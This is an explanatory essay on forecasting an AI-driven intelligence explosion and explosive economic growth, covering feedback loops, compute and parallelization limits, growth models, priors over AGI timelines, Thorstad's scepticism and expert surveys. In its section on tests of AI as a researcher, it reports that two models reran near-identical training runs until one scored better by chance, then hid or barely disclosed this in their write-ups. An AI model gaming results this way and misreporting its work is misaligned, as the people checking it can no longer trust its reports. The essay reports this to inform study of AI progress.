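A value only slightly above 1 would make the acceleration slow enough for other things, such as new chip factories, to matter more. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates account for limits on how efficient software can become.

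*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on AI test scores. The paper takes r to be about 1, and on its figures each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those points would have to roughly double the productivity of AI research, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

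Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. On this estimate, AI is already making AI research faster, but each boost leads to a smaller one and the effect dies away. The 9 percent figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong by enough to matter. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

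### Adding chip design and chip production

AI could also improve the chips it runs on, or run the factories that make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, estimate how likely each of these feedback loops is to speed itself up once AI has automated the work.

| Loop | r | Chance that it is enough alone | Chance when combined with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
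| Software | Around 1 | 50% | |
| Chip design | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The probabilities leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow down. If the loops were independent, the combined figures would be about 83 and 97 percent. Forethought's figures are lower because one underlying problem could weaken every loop. For example, extra intelligence might not help much if research mostly has to wait for results from the physical world.

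The estimate of r for chip design starts at 5, the value for all spending on chip research, and falls to 3 if thinking accounts for 60 percent of that spending. It then doubles to 6 to account for the more capable AI that better chips make possible. It drops to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and drops further because current chip technology is nearing physical limits. Unlike the estimate for software, it would probably stay above 1 even if there were large errors in these steps.

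The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are the slowest to start. A company can start using better software within days, but a new chip design has to be manufactured first, and a new factory takes years to build.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the number of chips stays the same while the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold, most of the researchers may end up waiting to run their tests.

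How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and the elasticity is 2, a company uses about 2 percent more computing per researcher. If the elasticity is zero, the ratio doesn't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing.

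The table shows how research effort changes if the number of researchers rises but computing doesn't. It assumes the two inputs matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times as many researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

A software loop running on a fixed stock of chips soon stalls if the elasticity is below 1, unless ideas are so easy to build on that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, the loop can keep going as long as r is high enough.

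Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one method and −0.10 with another. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the margin of error for −0.10 includes zero.

The two methods differ in what they count as the input alongside researchers. The first counts raw computing power. As it became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee, as if it could replace people. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model. These experiments became more expensive as the best models grew, but companies didn't replace them with more staff, so on this measure researchers and experiments are useful only together.

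Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second method, but its data are especially weak. Their only figure for research computing was OpenAI's for 2024, and they applied the same ratio of research to training computing to every company and year. This assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Better software doesn't help if experiments must keep pace with the best models, because it reduces the computing power needed to train both in the same proportion. The main reply is that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in large ones, and AI might learn to do this better. OpenAI staff seem to think that agents can make up for some missing computing power. OpenAI reports that the median researcher in a survey would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff,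 to keep its coding agents for three months.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. A shortage would affect AI research less than most fields, because models can learn from their own attempts whenever a computer can check the result, while in biology they may have to wait for the result of an experiment on living cells.

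### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

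Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. The economist Phil Trammell disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing useful if it writes the same paper as the first. More researchers help only if they can split the work into different parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

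Some steps also have to happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year. Companies can partly avoid this limit by training existing models further, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs.

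Trammell treats the ability to divide up research as a technology that can improve. If this ability keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual models still apply. If it falls somewhat behind, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it falls far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Automated researchers should be easier to organise than human ones because they can share notes and code instantly, and a new copy needs no training. This could allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so a million of them may pursue the same few. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks that existing estimates of r can't show when it will happen. Those estimates come from fields where the number of researchers grew gradually,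 so they are weak evidence about a jump from thousands to millions. Giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time could help show when adding more stops making a difference.

### The tasks left to people

In a review of Davidson's 2021 report, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that growth depends on the tasks an economy is worst at. In 2018, a single combine harvester in Illinois brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But farming's share of the American economy has fallen from about half to a few percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. The computation a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

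The same problem applies to research. Suppose AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does 95 percent of them instantly. If the human researchers all move to the remaining 5 percent, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many people, and research goes 20 times as fast until AI can do more. At 99 percent, research would go 100 times as fast. The remaining tasks therefore limit the speed of research, but the limit can be very high and rises quickly as AI takes over more of them. This is why the 2026 simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues could still produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks, provided automation advanced fast enough.

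The share of AI research that agents can do still varies widely by task. At OpenAI, they succeed on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involve launching them, and 25 percent of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. Changes in the lowest ratings should be a better sign of an approaching explosion than changes in the average.

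Uneven automation could also produce a short burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two parts that use computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power and AI makes one 100 times more efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. An observer might mistake the first months of such a burst for the start of an explosion.

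Davidson replied to Benjamin Jones that a lot of growth is possible before the hardest tasks limit it. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. Raising everyone to that level would increase output a hundredfold without any new kind of product, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth a year. AI could also give everyone expert medical, legal and business advice long before robots could build a new railway. This argument is stronger for services that need only a computer than for houses and land, which rich people also spend a lot on.

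### Machines, buildings and institutions

Output can grow explosively only if physical capital grows quickly too. If an economy growing 30 percent a year kept the same ratio of machines and buildings to output, it would have to double its stock of them every 2.6 years, while also replacing whatever wore out.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a broader version of this objection in a critique of Erdil and Besiroglu. He thinks their model relies too heavily on adding workers and machines. In his view, countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions. People who move from a poor country to the United States immediately close more than 40 percent of the wage gap, though their skills are the same. Qatar can hire almost as many foreign workers as it likes, but each extra one adds little.

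The Qatar example doesn't fit Erdil and Besiroglu's case very well, because Qatar adds workers without adding technology or machines in proportion, while their model increases all three. Hammond's point about institutions is harder to answer. He doubts that present laws and property rights could survive much faster change in a rich country. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year, but Hammond objects that China was catching up from a low base with existing technology.

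Slow construction limits the speed of growth more than it limits the feedback loop itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If robots and their factories took two years to reproduce themselves, their number would grow by 41 percent a year. If they took three years, growth would be 26 percent, just short of the usual definition of explosive. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends on whether an automated economy can copy its equipment in less than about two and a half years, at least until robots improve.

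Hammond expects an intelligence explosion despite his doubts about output, and he co-wrote Chan's paper on the subject. The two views are compatible because AI research can speed up on existing chips, while building power stations and roads can't.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI could do all the research. Direct tests show how far it still has to go.

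Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether AI could match a discovery people had already made, a training method that lets a model learn from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper on this method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave each one 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and asked it to invent a better training method.

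Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, mostly by adapting older techniques. A more generous count gives 35 percent, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, but they hid it or barely mentioned it in their write-ups. People therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

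In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

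The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, though 9 of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their failures were in judgement. They started with ideas much like the human authors', dropped the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests, and left more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly the same ways.

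Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them stricter. But peer review by people who don't know that AI wrote a paper isn't clearly better evidence. An AI system has written a paper that passed review at a workshop of a top conference, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

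Newer models do better, though none has passed this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on Epoch AI's task, but its training data probably included the paper, and it seems to have rebuilt part of the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper too, tried the method but abandoned it after getting poor results. So AI still has difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as having them. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from its work.

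Records from inside AI companies show faster change. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, Chan and colleagues report. Much of AI research is engineering or improving a score that a computer can calculate, and AI is already good at both. The failed tests are a reason to expect full automation later than these records alone suggest, but they aren't evidence that the loop would be weak once complete.

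### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus also used the elasticity of substitution, this time between information technology and everything else, when he searched economic statistics for early signs of a growth explosion. When computing gets cheaper, an economy uses more of it. If computing can easily replace other inputs, its use grows faster than its price falls, and its share of spending rises. If it can't, its share shrinks, as farming's did.

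Suppose the relative price of computing halves every three years. Spending on computing relative to everything else then doubles every six years if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.5, and halves every six years if it is 0.5. An economy heading for a singularity should show this relative spending rising, along with faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to machines instead of workers.

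Nordhaus found no sign that a singularity was approaching, and neither did Trammell and Korinek in their later update. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then. Chan and colleagues cite a calculation that AI companies are spending a larger fraction of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. That spending alone wouldn't satisfy Nordhaus's test, because investors are paying for much of it in the hope of future income. It would also have to keep rising as a share of the economy, and the rise would have to come from AI replacing other inputs.

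The tests give a long warning only if prices keep falling at their usual pace. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, computing's share of spending would take about 25 years to rise from 5 percent to 50 percent. If automated research halved the price of AI work every three months, the same rise would take about two years, and economic statistics might show it only after it was well under way.

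## Turning growth models into probabilities

Starting from the 2019 economy, Roodman's model of world output gives a 1 in 10^69 chance that growth never explodes. That figure applies only if his equation is right. A forecast also requires judging how likely the equation is to be right and what would happen if it were wrong.

### What the model's own odds leave out

In Roodman's equation, an economy either explodes or dwindles towards nothing. The chance of dwindling was 1 in 100 million starting from 10,000 BCE, when output was $1.6 billion, and 1 in 10^69 starting from 2019, when output was 46,000 times larger. Roodman points out in a footnote that his simulations don't allow for the equation having the wrong form.

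Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why that omission matters so much when a probability is extreme. They were writing about tiny estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, but they note that the argument works the same way for estimates close to certainty. For takeoff, it gives

chance of explosion = (chance if the model is right × chance the model is right) + (chance if the model is wrong × chance the model is wrong)

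In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

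Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite studies that found dose errors in 1 to 2 percent of hospital drug administrations and flaws in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals.

A model of 12,000 years of economic history is much more likely to be wrong than a dose calculation. If Roodman's model has a 90 percent chance of being right, and an explosion has a 20 percent chance if the model is wrong, the overall chance of an explosion is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92 percent. If the model has a 20 percent chance of being right, the overall chance is 36 percent. The table also varies the chance of an explosion if the model is wrong.

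| Chance the model is right | 5% chance of explosion otherwise | 20% otherwise | 50% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| 50% | 53% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 24% | 36% | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 24% | 53% |

The 1 in 10^69 has no visible effect on any of these numbers. Replacing it with 1 in 100 would lower the 92 percent by less than one point.

Ord and colleagues judge whether a model is right by looking separately at its theory, the particular model built on that theory, and the calculations. Here the theory is that a richer world improves its technology faster, and the model is a single equation with the same constants since 10,000 BCE. Someone might give the theory a 70 percent chance of being adequate, the model 50 percent if the theory is adequate, and the calculations 95 percent. Multiplying these gives a 33 percent chance that all three are adequate. If the chance of an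 explosion is 20 percent when any of them fails, the overall forecast is a 47 percent chance of an explosion.

The model's record should affect the second of those judgements. If the equation was right, the chance of its three large misses in a row in the nineteenth century was about 1 percent. Suppose a rival model that allows for jumps made such a run 10 percent likely. Someone who began with even odds between the two should then give the smooth equation only a 9 percent chance. But growth could still explode if it comes in jumps, so doubting Roodman's equation isn't enough to justify a low probability of explosive growth. The forecast then depends more on the right-hand side of the formula, which his model can't help estimate.

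### Weighting several models

One way to fill in that side is to weight several models by how plausible each seems. Davidson, for example, puts a weight of about 75 percent on population growth being the explanation for recent steady economic growth. The semi-endogenous model behind this explanation can still predict explosive growth if AI does the research, so the 75 percent is not the probability of stagnation.

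These invented numbers show how the weighting works. Suppose that under the semi-endogenous explanation, an explosion by 2100 has a 50 percent chance if AI becomes able to do nearly all work and no chance otherwise, and that under other explanations the chances are 20 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

| Chance that AI becomes capable enough | Forecast with 75% weight on the semi-endogenous explanation | Forecast with 50% weight |
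|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 12% |
| 80% | 34% | 29% |

Changing the weight by a third moves the forecast by a few percentage points, while changing the chance of capable AI more than doubles the forecast. In this example, a forecaster would learn more from studying AI than from settling the dispute among growth economists.

Davidson's figure of more than 10 percent for explosive growth this century was a minimum, and his own estimate was about 30 percent. Recent progress has raised the chance that AI becomes capable enough for such growth. Even if that were certain, the forecast would be 33 percent using his minimum one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow.

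He gives Roodman's original long-run curve less weight than a variant that starts from the world's actual recent growth and so predicts explosive growth about 40 years later. He also thinks forecasts of the near future should give more weight to the steady growth since 1900, for which the data are better, and forecasts of distant dates should give more weight to the 10,000-year record.

### The argument from ignorance

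A forecaster who trusts none of these models can still point out that growth has sped up before. The growth rate had risen tenfold by 1400 and tenfold again by shortly after 1900. Anyone who had ruled out rates above the observed range would have been wrong both times. Davidson calls this the ignorance story. If nobody understands why growth accelerated, we can't conclude from 120 years of steady growth that it won't accelerate again.

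The argument is good at ruling out probabilities near zero, but it doesn't determine what the probability should be. If the only evidence is the two tenfold rises in growth since 10,000 BCE, there has been one rise every 6,000 years, which makes the chance of another by 2100 about 1 percent. But world output doubled about 15.5 times over that period, or 7.75 times per rise. At 3 percent growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, which makes the chance about a third.

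Counting doublings, as Hanson did with his growth eras, seems more sensible than counting years, because far more happens in a modern century than in an ancient one. Counting doublings also lets demography affect the answer. If a shrinking population cut output growth to 1.5 percent a year, output would double only about 1.6 times by 2100, and the chance would fall from a third to a fifth. The record doesn't show which way of counting is right.

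### Counting failures to build AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed the same idea more carefully for AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year the person hears how much research and computing has gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

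He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely beforehand, then after n failures and no successes the next trial has a chance of

1 / (n + 2)

By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66. The chance of another failure was 65/66 that year, 66/67 the year after, and so on. Multiplying these chances over 16 years gives 65/81, or 80 percent, because nearly all the terms cancel. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 20 percent.

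But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten years. Hard research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The rule's estimates also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance of success within ten years would have been 99 percent.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a more realistic chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, the chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, becomes

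m / (N + n − 1 + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for a year of research is N = 300, which gives a 16/379, or 4.2 percent, chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 8.9 percent with N = 100 and 1.5 percent with N = 1,000.

He chose N by looking at how often comparable efforts succeed. He looked, for example, at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He considers all his comparisons weak and says another person could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that AI research had no clear "first trial" and that giving one a probability is useless.

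The objection is fair if the number is meant to describe a real event in 1956. But the number is still useful as a summary of how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, because it shows how little we can conclude from failure. Six more years without AGI lower the chance of reaching it in a given year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon can't base that view on the failures so far, and must have thought from the start that it would take centuries.

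Forecasters separately choose how quickly failures should lower their estimate of the chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1 in 100. In Davidson's preferred version, 100 failures reduce it to 1 in 200. If the forecaster were much surer of the starting figure, the same failures would reduce it only to 1 in 110.

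### Years, researchers or computing power

Davidson counts each year as a trial, but he also tries counting each 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or in the computing used to train the largest AI system so far. These are his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
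| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate nearly quadruples from the first row to the last because computing was growing much faster than research, and research faster than calendar time. Someone expecting AGI to come from large training runs therefore had reason to expect it sooner. The last row may even be too low, because it gives slightly more weight to the assumption that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 than to an alternative of $100 billion, and companies already spend billions of dollars on a single system.

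Falling birth rates affect the forecast date directly only if trials are counted in amounts of research rather than in calendar years. Davidson set the research rule to match the calendar rule when total research grows by 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. Judging by the number of papers, AI research seemed to be growing by about 11 percent a year, which raised the probability estimate from 4.2 to 7.9 percent. If AI research had been growing by 3 percent a year, the estimate would have been 3.2 percent.

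Those figures use a single growth rate from 1956 onward. A demographic slowdown would affect only future research, so the next table applies Davidson's formula from the end of 2026. It assumes that nobody has built AGI by then, that research has grown by 11 percent a year up to that point, and that the number of researchers grows at the rate shown afterward.

| Growth in AI researchers after 2026 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
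|---|---|---|
| 11% a year | 5.0% | 28% |
| 3% a year | 3.8% | 14% |
| None | 3.5% | 10% |
| Shrinking 1% a year | 3.4% | 9% |
| Any rate, counting calendar years | 2.6% | 17% |

The slowdown takes only one or two percentage points off the chance by 2036, but it cuts the chance by 2100 by half or more. The effect by 2036 is small because even a constant number of researchers would roughly double the total amount of AI research within ten years. If the forecast counts years or computing power instead of research, a fall in the number of researchers doesn't change the probability unless it also slows the growth of computing power.

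AI systems that do research make this distinction less clear. If their work counts as research, trials accumulate no matter how low the birth rate falls, but if it doesn't count, the rule omits the fastest-growing source of research.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests another unit, the number of people interested in when AI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially, half of these people live within the last doubling before AI arrives, so anyone asking the question now should expect it fairly soon. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of unit, which is a reason to distrust it. Research and computing are better units because they plausibly cause progress, while interest in the date probably doesn't.

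Davidson combined the three rules. He initially gave each a weight of 30 percent, with the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible, then reduced the weight of any rule that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the 2036 estimate ranged from 1 to 18 percent and the 2100 estimate from 5 to 35 percent.

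All these estimates leave out, by design, how capable AI has become. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made the near-term figures too high, because AI was still far from general. The omission now probably makes them far too low. They are useful as a starting point, to be updated on the evidence of the last five years. They are also probabilities of AGI, so estimating the chance of explosive economic growth takes a further step.

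### Few cases, shared data and long tails

There have been very few accelerations in growth, and they may not be separate. If the rises before and after 1400 were two stages of one long process, there has been only one acceleration instead of two. The chance of another by 2100, estimated by counting doublings of output, then falls from about a third to 18 percent.

Davidson's comparison with ambitious technologies has a similar weakness. People remember the projects that succeeded, so a list of examples tends to leave out the ones researchers abandoned.

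The starting date also affects the estimate. Davidson tried 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. This leaves fewer failures to count, so a high estimate based on calendar years rises from 9 to 12 percent. Starting centuries earlier keeps the estimate between 1 and 7 percent, even for someone who thought AGI fairly easy.

The choice of data matters far more for Roodman's equation. An earlier starting date changes humanity's takeoff from almost certain to very unlikely, and using population instead of output moves the median date by more than a century. Trying several series and reporting only one therefore hides much of the uncertainty.

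Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two arguments for a takeoff each have a 20 percent chance of being flawed. If they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4 percent. If a flaw in one would also be a flaw in the other, the chance is still 20 percent. Kremer's and Roodman's models are closer to being flawed together than independently, because both depend heavily on the *Atlas* estimates of ancient population.

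Evidence for delay can overlap in the same way. Falling birth rates are probably part of the reason growth is slower than Roodman's curve implies. If a forecaster has already moved Roodman's date from the 2040s to the 2070s because growth is slow, only the slowing that falling birth rates have yet to cause justifies moving it again.

A forecast can have a very long tail. Under Davidson's calendar rule with N = 300, a forecast made in 1956 would have had a median AGI date of 2255, with a 10 percent chance that AGI would take until after the year 4600. The average waiting time is infinite because each year without AGI lowers the estimated chance of success in the next, so the forecast has no meaningful average date. Looking only at the median can also mislead planners about the near term. In Epoch AI's summary of Davidson's combined forecast, the median is after 2100, but AGI has a 10 percent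 chance of arriving by about 2044.

### Thorstad's case for low odds

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) considers the claim that self-improving AI will get smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim should start with a low probability and that nobody has given good enough reasons to raise it. He accepts that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that growth would keep accelerating for so long afterwards.

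His first reason is that the claim of sustained acceleration requires extraordinary evidence. He takes von Foerster's population forecast as a warning against extrapolating accelerating growth, because growth that speeds up for a time often slows later. His other reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that hardware is running into physical limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it.

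The last of these is the most distinctive. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

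Thorstad also thinks the best-known arguments for the hypothesis are too weak to meet this burden. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and gave the computing pioneer Alan Turing as an example. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show that the pattern would last. He objects similarly that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples show how AI might improve quickly for a while but not why the improvement would continue.

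In the comments on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, critics object that standard growth models produce hyperbolic growth if AI can replace workers and output can buy more AI, even though the models assume that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad answers that he never called diminishing returns decisive, that his paper is about machine intelligence, and that economists are already debating explosive growth in output. He also distinguishes accelerating growth, where the rate keeps rising, from growth that has only jumped to a higher rate.

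That distinction is useful, but it weakens the case for ignoring takeoff. Output growth of 30 percent a year would be explosive even if the rate never rose. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply along similar lines in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They think the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

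They also defend the strong version with estimates of how fast software improves in response to research. A commenter found that they had misprinted the lower limit of one estimate as 0.082 instead of 0.82. The misprint doesn't affect their main argument, but it is the kind of error that Ord and colleagues had in mind. Such errors matter because much of this debate depends on whether estimates like these are above or below 1.

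How much evidence counts as extraordinary depends on the starting probability. A claim that starts at 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19, so raising it to 50 percent takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a claim that starts at 1 in 1,000, the evidence must be about 1,000 times as likely to reach the same 50 percent, which makes Thorstad's challenge much harder to meet.

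Some of the evidence Thorstad asked for has since appeared. He invited supporters to name a plausible measure of intelligence that was growing exponentially, and METR's time horizon has grown that way for years. It isn't a pure measure of intelligence, but it tracks the ability to do useful work. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed is more relevant, since Thorstad's doubts are about acceleration. One speedup doesn't show that growth would keep accelerating through many rounds of self-improvement, so his scepticism about the strong version remains reasonable. But that scepticism gives much less reason to doubt a few years of very rapid progress.

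### A range or a single number

A range is a more defensible summary of what growth models show than a single number. Davidson estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but equally careful people could have reached 1 or 18 percent with the same method. A range is useful only if the forecaster also explains what produces each end. Davidson's low end comes mainly from assuming that AGI was very hard to begin with, and the high end from counting research and computing since 2000.

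The ends of such a range aren't error bars, because nobody has a long record of takeoffs from which to calculate how often the truth falls inside it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the position of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s engineers, who warned of disaster without large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that people managing risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

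Sometimes the range is enough for that choice. If a precaution is justified whenever the chance of takeoff within ten years is above 1 percent, someone whose range is 2 to 20 percent should take it and needn't argue about the exact figure. If it is justified only above 10 percent, the range isn't enough, and the decision-maker has to pick a number, openly or not. Picking it openly is better because others can then question the assumptions behind it and later compare it with what happened.

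## What surveys, forecasting panels and markets say

Forecasters who use growth models must choose many of the probabilities themselves, so it helps to know what other informed people have chosen. Surveys cover when AI will match people at most kinds of work, when it will do AI research without them, and how fast output will grow. Many respondents expect very capable AI within a few decades, but few expect the economy to grow much faster than it does now.

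### Recent answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers. The respondents were 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is smaller but answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, industry staff and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates. Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the answers into a running median. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports what economists and AI specialists expect for growth in the United States. The table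 also includes one person's forecast, from *Automating AI Research* (2026) by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

| Subject | Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Grace and colleagues: 1,714 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Capability | Grace and colleagues: 774 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 |
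| Capability | Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% yes; if yes, median 2050 |
| Capability | Metaculus: public forecasters, July 2026 | When will someone announce the first general AI system? | Median November 2030 |
| Automated research | Clark: one person, May 2026 | Will AI be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028? | Over 60% |
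| Automated research | Grace and colleagues: 299 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | If AI does nearly all research, will technology advance over ten times faster within five years? | About an even chance |
| Output | Karger and colleagues: 69 economists, October 2025 to February 2026 | How fast will US output grow in 2045–2049? | 2.5% a year |
| Output | Karger and colleagues: 52 AI specialists, same dates | The same | 3.0% a year |

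The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 2047. The panel gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, which makes the overall chance 40 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by about 2057. Its definition of AGI is also demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

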